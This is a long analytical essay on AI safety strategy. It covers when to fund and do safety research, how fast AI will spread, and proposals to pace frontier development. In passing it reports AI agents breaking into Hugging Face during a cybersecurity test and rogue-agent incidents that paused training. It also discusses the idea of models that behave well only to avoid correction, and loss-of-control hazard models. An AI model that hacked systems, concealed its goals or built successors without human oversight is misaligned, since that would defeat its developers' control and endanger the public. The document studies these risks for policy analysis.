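In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) replies to Ord with a different argument for early research. Nobody knows how hard the safety problem is, and the work needed to solve it could range over several orders of magnitude. He therefore assumes that the chance of success rises roughly with the logarithm of x, the total work done by the deadline. Each doubling of x then raises the chance by the same amount, and one more unit of work raises it by an amount proportional to 1/x.

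These diminishing returns favor an early start if the deadline might come early. An early deadline leaves fewer total hours of work, so each hour counts for more, and only people who have already started can contribute. Diminishing returns alone do not favor starting early, because the value of an hour depends on the total done by the deadline, whenever people do the work.

Cotton-Barratt compares work aimed at AI that arrives soon (S), within 20 years, with work aimed at AI that arrives later (L), 20 to 70 years away. In his direct model, today's work has no effect on how much others do. The ratio of the two values is

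v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S).

Here p is the probability of each scenario, n is the relevance of work done now, and r is the total relevant work that people will have done by the deadline. In his growth model, each field grows exponentially from whatever it has already reached, so the ratio depends on h, the work done so far:

v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S).

He collected estimates from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford center where he worked.

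| Ratio | Estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, soon to later | eight, from 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| Relevance of work now, soon to later | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
| Total work by the deadline, later to soon | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |
| Work done so far, later to soon | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 |

At the median values, work aimed at early arrival is worth 3.3 times as much as work aimed at late arrival in the direct model (0.22 × 1.5 × 10), and 0.66 times as much in the growth model (0.22 × 3).

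The results differ because the models treat the large future workforce differently. In the direct model, if AI comes late, an hour of work today counts for less because ten times as much other work is done. In the growth model, an hour today leads to some of that later work. Adding 1% to the stock now leaves it 1% larger at any later date, and with logarithmic returns an extra 1% is worth the same whatever the total. The factor of ten therefore drops out, and the low probability of early arrival outweighs the smaller amount of past work on that scenario.

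Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie in between and drew only a weak conclusion in favor of more work on early arrival. His caution is justified because the estimates vary so widely: in the direct model, combining the lowest figure for each ratio gives 0.12, and combining the highest gives 153. He also noted that a different rate of diminishing returns could change the answer substantially.

The median probability ratio corresponded to an 18% chance that AI would arrive by 2035, assuming it arrived by 2085. If the other medians are unchanged, work on early arrival is the better choice in the direct model when that chance is above about 6%, and in the growth model when it is above 25%. Forecasts have since moved much earlier. Ord now gives 2038 as his median for AI that transforms the world, and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo gives 2030 for AI that matches top experts at nearly all mental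 work. With dates like these, work on early arrival is probably the better choice in both models, though the other ratios have surely changed since 2015 too.

### How fast to spend the money

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) examines how quickly donors should spend their money. It models a single funder who controls all the philanthropic capital set aside for AI safety. Each year the funder divides this capital among research, influence over AI developers, and savings that earn a return. The funder's goal is to maximize the chance that AGI goes well, whenever it arrives.

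On their central guesses, the stock of research R grows at the rate

dR/dt = x^0.3 − 0.03·R,

where x is yearly spending on research. The second term covers research that becomes irrelevant or forgotten. Because of the exponent, doubling a year's spending produces only 23% more research. Leaving aside interest and the 3% loss, a sum spread evenly over ten years buys five times as much research as the same sum spent in one. A last-minute surge is therefore a poor substitute for steady work.

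The funder starts with $4 billion, which grows by 20% a year at first, eventually slowing to 8.5%. Influence fades with a half-life of 2.8 years, and a discount rate of 2% a year allows for other disasters that would make the work useless. Cook chose the values for the model's roughly 40 adjustable inputs, and says he spent as little as five minutes thinking about some of them.

The best schedule depends on the median date for AGI and on how hard safety is. Cook and Corlouer report these approximate shares of capital to spend each year from 2022 to 2030:

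| Difficulty of safety | AGI by 2030 | AGI by 2040 | AGI by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% to 7% |

They estimate that actual spending is no more than 3% a year. In the middle case, the best schedule makes the chance of success about 15% higher, in relative terms, than spending 4% every year. A later version, which draws nearly all the inputs at random from ranges, gives a lower recommendation of about 8% a year until 2030 and 6% afterward.

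Across the cases in the table, the arrival date affects the recommended rate most. If safety is hard, moving the median arrival date from 2030 to 2050 cuts the rate by at least four-fifths. Cook and Corlouer think the biggest weakness is another assumption, that hardly anyone outside the funder's control does useful research. If outsiders do a lot of it, the funder's schedule barely matters.

They also tested what they call highly serial research and found that it warranted faster spending. But in that test, research becomes more expensive as knowledge accumulates, and no step has a minimum duration. The result therefore doesn't settle how much of a head start research needs when its steps must be done in order.

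They guess that the final months will bring almost the opposite of Bostrom's safety windfall. They allow for a "fire alarm", a short period when everyone knows AGI is close, but they expect that doubling the budget during it would yield less than 4% more research, because only a few people inside the leading companies would have the access they need. Both guesses could be right if those insiders make fast progress that money can't speed up. Funders would then have to train the insiders beforehand.

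The original model left out the risk that saved money could be lost. Cook and Corlouer based their starting figure on $32.3 billion held by sympathetic donors. That total included the $17 billion fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt less than three weeks after they published. In the later version of the model, capital can shrink as well as grow.

### Planning for several dates at once

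Ord has changed his advice since 2014. In his March 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*, he argues that nobody has enough evidence to plan around a single date. His own 80% range for transformative AI runs from 3 years to 100. Even Kokotajlo, known for expecting AI soon, has an 80% range from 2027 to after 2050.

He therefore recommends a mix of work that prepares for both early and late arrival. Governments, universities and civil society should hedge more against early arrival, when the world would be least prepared. Many people who already work on AI risk, however, hedge so strongly against early arrival that they could be neglecting work that takes longer to produce results, such as foundational research, doctorates, and new fields or organizations.

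Ord illustrates this with a book that takes five years to have an effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the book keeps roughly 80% of the value it would otherwise have. If someone's best option takes five to ten years to have an effect, he guesses that it is still the best about half the time after accounting for the chance that transformative AI arrives first.

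He also accepts a version of Cotton-Barratt's point that AI safety is likely to be more neglected now than later, which makes direct work more valuable today. He thinks this neglect sometimes matters more than the chance that a longer project finishes too late. In 2014, he wanted to leave most direct research to later decades.

The 80% figure allows for the chance that AI arrives before a project is finished, but a project can also finish in time and be out of date. If new computing capacity keeps doubling every nine months, it grows about a hundredfold in five years. By the time a doctoral student who studies the quirks of one current model graduates, nobody may be using anything like it. Ord likewise advises less enthusiasm for plans tailored to the present. He wrote before the acceleration that Amodei dates to the summer of 2026, which is a reason to put more weight on the early years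 than Ord did.

### The size of the safety field

In 2025 roughly 1,100 people worked full-time at AI safety organizations or on safety teams elsewhere, about 600 of them on technical research. In 2022 there were 400, including 300 on technical research. These counts miss many academics who work on safety without calling it that. Olson (2026) estimates in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* that the people working to make AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight.

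The technical safety workforce has grown by about 21% a year since 2010, doubling every 3.6 years. The AI computing capacity added each quarter doubles every nine months, so it grows almost thirtyfold in the same 3.6 years. Unless AI does much of the safety research, the amount of computing capacity per safety researcher will keep rising steeply.

Published research has grown much faster than the workforce. The three main machine-learning conferences accepted 9 safety papers in 2019 and 744 in 2025, so the number roughly doubled every year. Of all the safety papers accepted from 2019 through the first two of the three conferences in 2026, three-quarters date from the last two years and 5% from the first four. Safety research is thus about as concentrated in recent years as compute is. The exact shares depend on how one classifies the papers, because the boundary between safety and neighboring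 subjects is fuzzy.

Most of this growth comes from outside the dedicated safety community. In 2019, five of the nine papers had a traceable link to a safety organization or funder, compared with about 16% in 2026. The early community may have inspired some of the newcomers, but many would probably have entered the field anyway as language models became important. That weakens Cotton-Barratt's growth model, in which early work drives later work. It also means that Cook and Corlouer's model has a serious omission, because it leaves out research from outside the safety community.

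Training people also takes time. Research fellowships expect to graduate 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, about twice the field's full-time workforce in 2025, but organizations still struggle to find senior researchers to supervise them. A fellowship can train a junior researcher in months, but a mentor needs years of experience, so a late increase in funding cannot quickly produce more mentors.

### What became of the early research

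Some early lines of research shaped what came after, so the papers from before 2023 matter more than their 5% share implies. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by asking people which of two video clips looked better. OpenAI later used this kind of training, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, to make ChatGPT out of a language model that continued text. Versions of the method became standard in the industry. Its success also helped make AI a huge business, so even in this case the net effect on safety is open to dispute.

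Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, began largely with image classifiers, years before chatbots were common. It is now the largest branch of safety research, with 28% of the papers. Interpretability research produced the 2024 discovery about refusal that Anthropic's agents used against jailbreaks.

Early theoretical work has also had some success. In 2019 Evan Hubinger and colleagues argued that training could produce a system that has its own goals and behaves well only to avoid correction. No model was known to do this at the time. Developers now test for it, and the idea underlies much of the current concern about scheming.

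The steps in these cases seem to have taken several years each, but the cases don't prove that the work had to take so long. The field was tiny, and researchers often had to wait for better models. In the online discussion *What are the best examples of progress in AI Safety research*, Paul Christiano, the lead author of the 2017 work, writes that developers will not deploy today's algorithms directly in the systems that matter. Someone would probably have developed any effective algorithm later anyway. He thinks early algorithms are mainly useful for speeding up later ones and giving researchers practice.

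Other early work led to much less. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), founded in 2000, was one of the first organizations to work on the problem. From 2013 it concentrated on agent foundations, a mathematical theory of how idealized agents reason and decide. In 2017 it shifted to a new program with more engineering. MIRI (2024) quotes its leaders as saying in December 2020 that this program had "largely failed". MIRI thinks the whole field, itself included, has made little progress compared with what is needed, and since 2023 it has put policy and public communication ahead of research.

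Agent foundations accounts for only 27 of the 2,328 conference papers. But a MIRI employee, in the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, calls the team "a slam dunk at the time" and says that many of its ideas have become basic to discussions of agency. Conference papers are a poor measure of that kind of influence. Still, the theory was about idealized reasoners, and the systems that arrived were large neural networks trained on human text. Ord's nearsightedness argument predicts this kind of mismatch.

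Successes and failures are easy to pick out in hindsight, and a handful of examples isn't enough to estimate what share of early research pays off. Still, early work seems to have lasted best when it studied the kind of system that later became dangerous. Two of the three successful lines of research involved experiments on real neural networks, and the third was about how such networks might go wrong in training.

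### Szilárd's head start

People have rarely prepared for a new technology long in advance. AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* (2016) describes a search for past efforts that resembled AI safety. Each effort had to address a new threat that leading scientists were not concerned about, rely on a complex prediction, and involve a remedy with little other use. People also had to act at least fifteen years ahead and without much feedback. The search found four reasonable candidates. Three were efforts by the physicist Leó Szilárd to limit the danger of nuclear weapons, and the fourth was a 1914 novel by H. G. Wells that imagined such weapons.

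Szilárd thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and quickly saw that it might make a bomb possible, partly because he had read Wells. He applied for a patent in 1934, and the British Admiralty accepted it in 1936 and kept it secret. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarizes Katja Grace's detailed study of the case, says it is unclear whether he wanted to hide the idea or bring it to the military's attention, but the patent did neither. The Nuclear Museum's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) adds that some of the patent's science was wrong.

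Szilard achieved more after the discovery of fission showed what a bomb would require. In 1939 and 1940 he persuaded many physicists to withhold sensitive results. Fermi, for example, did not publish his finding that graphite could work in a reactor. Ord thinks this probably forced the German program to rely on heavy water, whose supply was vulnerable. But Soviet scientists did publish accurate measurements of graphite, and the Germans seem not to have noticed.

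The French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie refused to hold back a paper on the neutrons that fission releases, and Grace found that its publication led several countries to start weapons programs. She concludes that Szilárd probably slowed the German project, although it fell far behind the American one for other reasons. The letter that Szilárd and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt led to a government committee, but apparently didn't cause the American program to accelerate later.

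Szilárd's case gives little support to early technical work on a distant threat. His most specific early measure, the patent, accomplished almost nothing, and his main successes came within about six years of the bomb. His reputation was more useful. In May 1940 the physicist Louis Turner sent him a paper on how to make the element now called plutonium and asked whether it should stay secret. Szilárd saw that the element offered a much easier route to a bomb, which Turner had not realized, and got him to delay publication. Turner had written to Szilárd because physicists already knew that he worried about such things.

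## The case for adapting as effects appear

Szilárd had to act on a prediction. People who favor adapting think governments and companies can mostly avoid that with AI, because its effects will spread slowly enough for them to notice harms and respond. Even if compute doubles every seven to nine months, hospitals and law firms change how they work more slowly.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the main case for this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed society profoundly but over decades. They expect AI capabilities to keep increasing, but they think the benefits and risks come mainly from deployment, so laboratory progress is a poor guide to when the effects will arrive. If they are right, people will still be finding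 new uses for AI long after compute stops growing, and most use will come after the final doublings, as in the earlier calculation for flat use.

### Four stages and their speed limits

Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. The number of AI papers doubles in less than two years, but Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that ideas advance as fast. They point to an analysis of more than a billion citations, which found that new ideas had more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more papers. AI researchers neglected neural networks for decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to gradually take a larger part in AI research, without a sudden moment when it begins to improve itself.

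Turning a method into a product takes longer when mistakes can cause harm. The program AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself, since losing a game does no harm. Driverless cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more realistic driving, which produced better data. That process took more than two decades because developers could not safely rush it. Developers may also have to repeat the loop in each industry, because much of what an organization knows is unwritten. Exam scores are a poor measure of progress toward a working product. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but the exam rewards recall of legal knowledge far more than the judgment lawyers need to prepare a filing.

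People then have to adopt the product, and they are slowest where errors are dangerous. A tool for predicting sepsis from the hospital software company Epic looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made.

Organizations also have to change how they work to get the full benefit. Electricity barely affected productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned their buildings around production lines, and they also had to hire and train workers differently. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan illustrates the four stages with software. Language models are the invention, AI code editors are the product, people making simple apps for themselves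 are the early adopters, and extreme personalization is the eventual adaptation.

Adapting still requires work in advance. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to gather evidence on how people use AI and to build resilience, the ability to cope with unexpected developments. They would regulate each industry as problems emerge, much as financial regulators introduced automatic trading halts after the Flash Crash of 2010. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few trusted developers, because this would concentrate power and leave defenders with weaker tools.

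### A twenty-year forecast

Ege Erdil, a former Epoch AI researcher, reaches a similar conclusion about speed with a different argument. *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) gives a median estimate of about 20 years until AI can do all remote work, and a 30% chance that it happens within ten.

Erdil estimates that remote workers worldwide earn about $20 trillion a year, and asks when the chip maker Nvidia's revenue would reach that level. Exponential growth would take it there in seven or eight years. But since early 2023, its annualized revenue had risen roughly linearly, by $20 billion each quarter, and at that pace it would take centuries. Erdil expects something in between. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, ten times in all, but has doubled at most twice since 2000 after inflation.

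Many forecasts with shorter timelines rely on AI automating AI research and so speeding up its own development. Erdil thinks a shortage of computing power for experiments would probably prevent this, and that a researcher's job is about as hard to automate as remote work in general. He sees only a 10% chance that, within the decade and without much more compute, algorithmic progress will speed up tenfold for at least a few months. He expects the real acceleration to come after AI has automated much of the economy. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* gives his median date for US economic growth above 5% a year as 2055 to 2060.

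His last argument is that AI will at first need about as much computing power as the human brains it replaces. He estimates that all human brains together perform roughly 10²⁵ operations a second, and that Nvidia's data-center chips could perform 4 × 10²¹ at the end of 2024. Closing that gap takes a little over eleven doublings, which AI would complete between 2031 and 2033 if its computing power doubles every seven to nine months. His argument therefore supports a twenty-year forecast only if compute growth slows a lot or equal computing power isn't enough.

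Erdil doesn't say how people should plan. Long timelines favor capacity building and research with many serial steps. But even his forecast gives about a 50% chance that remote work will be automated within 20 years, and both of Cotton-Barratt's models favor work on early arrival at probabilities well below that. If automating remote work is a reasonable stand-in for dangerous AI, someone who shares his forecast should still put much of today's effort into the early scenarios.

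### How fast AI is spreading

Google's Gemini app alone has more than a billion users, and AI companies are rapidly automating their own coding. Amodei's account of faster progress since the summer of 2026 is evidence against both Erdil's doubts about AI research and the gradual change that Narayanan and Kapoor predicted.

But a product can have many users who each use it very little. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of US adults used generative AI, but only 0.5% to 3.5% of all work hours involved it. The estimated gain in labor productivity was 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that an hour of work with AI produced about 25% more than an hour without it. Use has grown a lot since, but if the share of hours has quadrupled and the benefit per hour is the same, the gain is still at most 3.5 percentage points.

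Revenue per chip was also slow to reflect better models. Erdil estimated in April 2025 that the AI industry earned about $10,000 a year for each H100-equivalent, close to the world's average output per person. The figure had not risen since ChatGPT came out, although models had become far more capable. The industry was growing by adding chips.

Driverless cars show how long the later stages can take even when the technology works. Cruise lost its license after a poor safety record and fell behind Waymo, which had expanded more cautiously. Narayanan and Kapoor take this as evidence that markets and light regulation can reward safety. That effect probably depends on how visible crashes are and how easily people can tell who was at fault. They acknowledge that social media companies faced much less pressure, because it is hard to prove that a recommendation algorithm caused a particular harm.

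AI seems to spread quickly where mistakes do little harm and users can change their habits without needing permission, and more slowly elsewhere. AI companies are an extreme case of fast adoption. They invent the methods, build the tools and use them in the same offices, so there is little delay between stages.

### Learning while adopting

If people will learn about AI's harms gradually, governments have to decide how fast to let AI spread in the meantime. Economists disagree about this, mainly because they assume that the learning comes from different sources.

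Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine an economy in which each sector can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one. There is a chance µ that the technology will at some point prove disastrous. If so, the disaster strikes at a rate λ, and each sector already using the technology has a chance η of being unable to switch back. It is best for a sector to adopt once

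extra output > µ · λ · η · L,

where L is the present value of the loss from being stuck. Every year without a disaster is reassuring, and the odds µ/(1 − µ) shrink by a factor of e^(−λ) a year. Sectors where misuse would do the least damage should adopt first, and the others should follow at an increasing pace.

In their worked example, the probability that a disaster is coming, µ, starts at 20%, and a disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 quiet years µ has fallen to about 8%, and after 40 to about 3%. If the new technology raises annual growth from 2% to 2.6%, full adoption should take about 40 years, and if it raises growth to 3.8%, almost 60. Faster growth justifies more caution in this model because the damage grows with the technology's capabilities, while a short delay sacrifices little compared with the enormous future benefits. Firms left to themselves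 adopt too quickly because they bear only part of the damage.

The key assumption is that people learn at the same rate however many sectors use the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and assumes the opposite. In his model, a fraction x of the economy uses AI in the first of two periods. If AI is harmful, the chance that anyone notices is also x. If nobody notices any harm, the estimated chance that AI is harmful falls from µ to

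µ(1 − x) / (1 − µx).

With no use, x is zero and nobody learns anything. Waiting has no value in itself.

AI brings a benefit b per unit of use, and harmful AI also does damage d, which is larger than b. The table shows the best first-period adoption rate when b is 1, d is 4 and the second period counts 90% as much as the first. Two formulas in the draft contain algebraic errors, so these figures come from maximizing the draft's payoffs directly.

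| Chance that AI is harmful | No learning | Learning, reversible | Learning, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 69% |
| 28% | 0% | 100% | 42% |
| 35% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 45% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When people can stop using AI, it is worth trying at a 35% chance of harm, despite an expected loss in the first period. When they can't, partial adoption is often best because it gives some information and limits the damage.

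The better assumption depends on the harm. Testers can find out before release whether a model helps people design pathogens, but not how years of using chatbots affect students' learning. Acemoglu and Lensman give the use of chatbots in schools as an example of adoption that may be impossible to reverse. They concede that early adoption may help people learn about a technology's effects. But if people learn in proportion to use and use grows exponentially, half of what they learn comes in the last doubling, when reversing course is likely to be hardest.

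Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow both kinds of learning. In their model, a firm expands a technology that nobody can later scale back. The firm may learn things the regulator doesn't know, and it cares less about the harms than society does, or gains more from success. The regulator wants a rule that protects society whatever the firm learns. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that an adaptive speed limit gives the best worst-case guarantee. The regulator works out how far it would expand the technology itself, given what it knows so far, and forbids the firm to go further. The firm faces no penalty below that cap, which can rise after good news and stays where it is after bad news.

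The cap works because the firm is more willing to take risks than the regulator. If the firm goes right up to the cap, society does as well as it would with the regulator in charge. If the firm stops short of it, society also benefits, because even a firm inclined to take too much risk has decided to wait. A tax doesn't give this protection. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) shows that under a tax, a lack of disasters can make a firm just optimistic enough to continue at every step, when a regulator with the same beliefs would stop.

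The result assumes the regulator can measure the technology's scale and enforce the cap. It also gives no number for the cap, which depends on how likely and severe the harms are.

### Danger that comes before adoption

The main objection to adapting is that some of the worst dangers don't depend on wide use. State hazard and step hazard both build up inside an AI company even if no customer uses its models. In Gan's (2026) model of loss of control over AI, from *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the monthly danger depends on how capable the best AI is, how fast it is improving and how much safety research has achieved, but not on the number of customers.

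Cyberattacks don't depend on wide adoption either. A criminal who sends a million fraudulent emails can tolerate a failure rate that no hospital would accept. Koh and Sanguanmoo wrote in June 2026 that more powerful AI systems had not caused significant harm, and that the 2023 call for a pause looked premature in hindsight. The next month, according to the independent evaluator METR, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

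Narayanan and Kapoor reply that defenders can also use AI to find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers find them. They would put most protection outside the model, in email filters, access controls and secure infrastructure. A model that writes a persuasive email can't distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, but a filter can catch a fraudulent email whoever wrote it. They expect the same defenses to help against AI that acts against its developers' intentions.

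They also think organizations will give AI important powers only after it has proved reliable in smaller tasks. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible tried to steal them, its owners would shut it down long before trusting it with anything important. An AI system might behave well only until it had more power, but they see this as an engineering problem that developers can work on by examining the model's internals and using other AI to detect deception. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that further research could show the true risk to be zero. Their analysis excludes military AI.

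The reply about cyberattacks conflicts with their own account of adoption. If a hospital takes years to adopt AI, it may also take years to adopt AI-assisted defenses, while attackers can use AI without anyone's approval. Software companies can reduce this delay by fixing flaws centrally, but their customers still have to install the fixes. The argument about earning trust in small steps is weakest inside AI companies, where agents already write and run code for the research that produces their successors.

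Evidence of slow adoption can't settle this dispute. *AI is not normal technology*, a response to the essay, accepts that effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor say they find it hard to reach a middle ground with *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, because the two sides disagree about how technology changes society.

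An adaptive speed limit could cover some of the danger inside AI companies, because Koh and Sanguanmoo define a technology's scale to include development as well as deployment. To limit development, a regulator would have to see what companies are building before they release it and be able to stop them from building something stronger.

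## The case for slowing the last stretch

If safety research goes best when researchers can study nearly dangerous systems, and steady doubling leaves little time to do so, developers could lengthen that time. A company that stops improving its models for a year gives its safety researchers a year with systems that newer ones might otherwise replace within weeks. People in the field call this pacing, which means deliberately slowing AI capability growth so that safety work can keep up.

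Pacing doesn't have to slow the growth of compute. Chip makers can keep doubling the world's stock of AI chips every seven to nine months while developers use a smaller share of it to build stronger models and a larger share to do safety research or serve paying customers.

### Amodei's proposals and Anthropic's delay

In September 2026, Amodei argued for slowing down now because he had seen faster progress since the summer and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable swarm could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

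He proposed three steps. First, each leading company would let outside evaluators work inside it. Second, companies and governments in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Third, those governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. He wanted to slow progress without halting it, and he expected it to still seem fast.

In November, Amodei (2026) followed this with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines possible legislation for what he calls "this most treacherous stretch of the journey". Companies would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it or using it internally, and the government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. The most concrete limit on speed is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a significantly more capable new model to help build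 future ones. Amodei wants to prevent a loop in which each model builds its successor without human intervention or understanding.

Anthropic delayed pretraining (the first stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment work. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance the frontier to projects such as alignment. According to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026), it will also wait 14 days before using a new model to improve future ones.

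Both Anthropic and OpenAI had already paused some training that summer. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the pause followed the Hugging Face attack, and that OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning runs were still on hold in mid-August. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own. The November delay differs because, according to Amodei, no incident prompted it.

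Some people doubt that the pause is much of a sacrifice. In the online discussion of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader asks whether Anthropic had finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replies that someone inside the company would probably expose a fake pause. The staff transfers are harder to explain as ordinary scheduling.

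### How much time these steps buy

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, has estimated how much each measure would delay advanced AI. Lifland (2026) reports these estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. All are medians with wide uncertainty.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
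|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait before using each new model for research | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

The six-week delay in pretraining pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, although Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because the delay affects one training run while the company's other research and development continues. Researchers can still improve their algorithms and keep training the models they have. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) find it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough to become superhuman AI researchers through further training alone. If so, the next pretraining run isn't a bottleneck, and the chips reserved for it can run other experiments during the delay.

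Two or three days is a fair estimate of how much later dangerous AI would arrive, but it doesn't account for what Anthropic does with the six weeks. Better security also makes the finished model harder for a rival to steal, even if dangerous AI arrives no later.

A waiting period has more effect because it applies to every new model and slows the research that produces the next. But companies can keep using their previous model, which is only slightly behind. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay exceeds the wait because slower research at each stage also postpones the models that would have sped up later stages.

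Amodei hoped for an extra year or two. His 60- to 90-day wait provides less than half a year, even on Lifland's generous assumption that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Limiting the compute available for capability research would do more. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) describe an example company that uses 64% of its compute for this research. They roughly estimate that capping the share at 15% from January 2027 would delay the period of runaway AI progress by a year.

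### A delay of ten years

The AI Futures Project doesn't think even that is enough. Lifland writes that making the risk very small will take many years of slower development, because researchers are more than a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so the two countries would need an agreement. He wants AI companies to pause research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the US is serious. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, the US would resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

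The group's *AI 2040* is a detailed scenario of what success might look like, presented as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the US and China agree to slow down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the extra decade goes into solving alignment, spreading AI's power widely and keeping the process reversible. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes Thomas Larsen, one of the group's researchers, as wanting development to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

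The group also has proposals for the US alone. In August 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues set out four options in *How to pace the US frontier*:

- a temporary pause on improving the most capable models
- minimum shares of compute for outside customers (70%, for example) and for published safety research (25%)
- a rule that companies may automate AI research only with models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier
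- a limit on the risk each company may create, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe a month, with outside experts making the assessments

Even the last of these could allow a lot of danger. If three companies each stayed at the 1% limit for a year, their combined hazard would be 0.36, which means about a 30% chance of catastrophe. The limit makes sense only if companies spend little time near it.

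Amodei and the AI Futures Project mostly agree on the direction of policy but disagree about how quickly safety research can succeed. Amodei thinks a year or two could greatly reduce the risk, while the AI Futures Project thinks the work could take a decade. How long the work takes determines whether one country can slow down safely within its lead.

### A year's head start for safety

Gan, an economist, works through what a slowdown could achieve during the takeoff period, which runs from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at nearly all mental work. A company divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. With time t in months, its compute grows as

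K(t) = K₀ · e^(Gt),

where G is set so that compute doubles every six months and quadruples in a year. Capability F rises from 0 at the start of the takeoff period to 1 at the end, at the rate

dF/dt = φ(F) · √(x·K).

Here x is the share of compute that goes to capability research. The square root means four times the compute only doubles the pace. The factor φ(F) grows tenfold over the period because better models speed up research. At full speed, the company spends 50% of its compute on capability research, 5% on safety and 45% on customers. It finishes in 18 months, and half of the rise in capability comes in the last three.

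Suppose the company waits τ months before it begins. At every stage of the path it then has e^(Gτ) times as much compute as it would have had without the wait. It can therefore use exactly the same amount for capability research by spending a smaller share,

x = 0.5 · e^(−Gτ).

After a year, e^(Gτ) is 4, so the share of its compute that the company needs falls from one-half to one-eighth. The company reaches every level of capability exactly a year late and has seven-eighths of its compute free for other work. With the doubling times of seven to nine months discussed earlier, it would need about 15% to 20% of its compute instead of 12.5%.

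Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge S:

dS/dt = 0.086 · a · y(s), with y(s) = 0.5 + 0.5 · √(s/0.05).

A company spends a share s of its compute on safety, and its safety research has productivity a, for which Gan's central value is 1. At the usual share of 5%, the rate of learning, y, is 1, and a month of research removes 8.3% of all later hazard. If the company puts all its compute into safety, twenty times the usual share, it learns only 2.7 times as fast, because half of the usual learning needs no dedicated compute and the other half has diminishing returns to compute.

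The hazard per month is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) · dF/dt] · e^(−S),

where h is state hazard and k is step hazard per unit of capability gained. Adding ln 2, or about 0.69, to S halves both.

Gan's regulator promises to keep the combined hazard from three companies at or below 0.0492 a month and to delay no level of capability by more than 12 months, because a longer delay would let a rival catch up. Without any safety knowledge, the final system would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the limit, so research has to halve the hazard about 5.8 times (log₂ 57).

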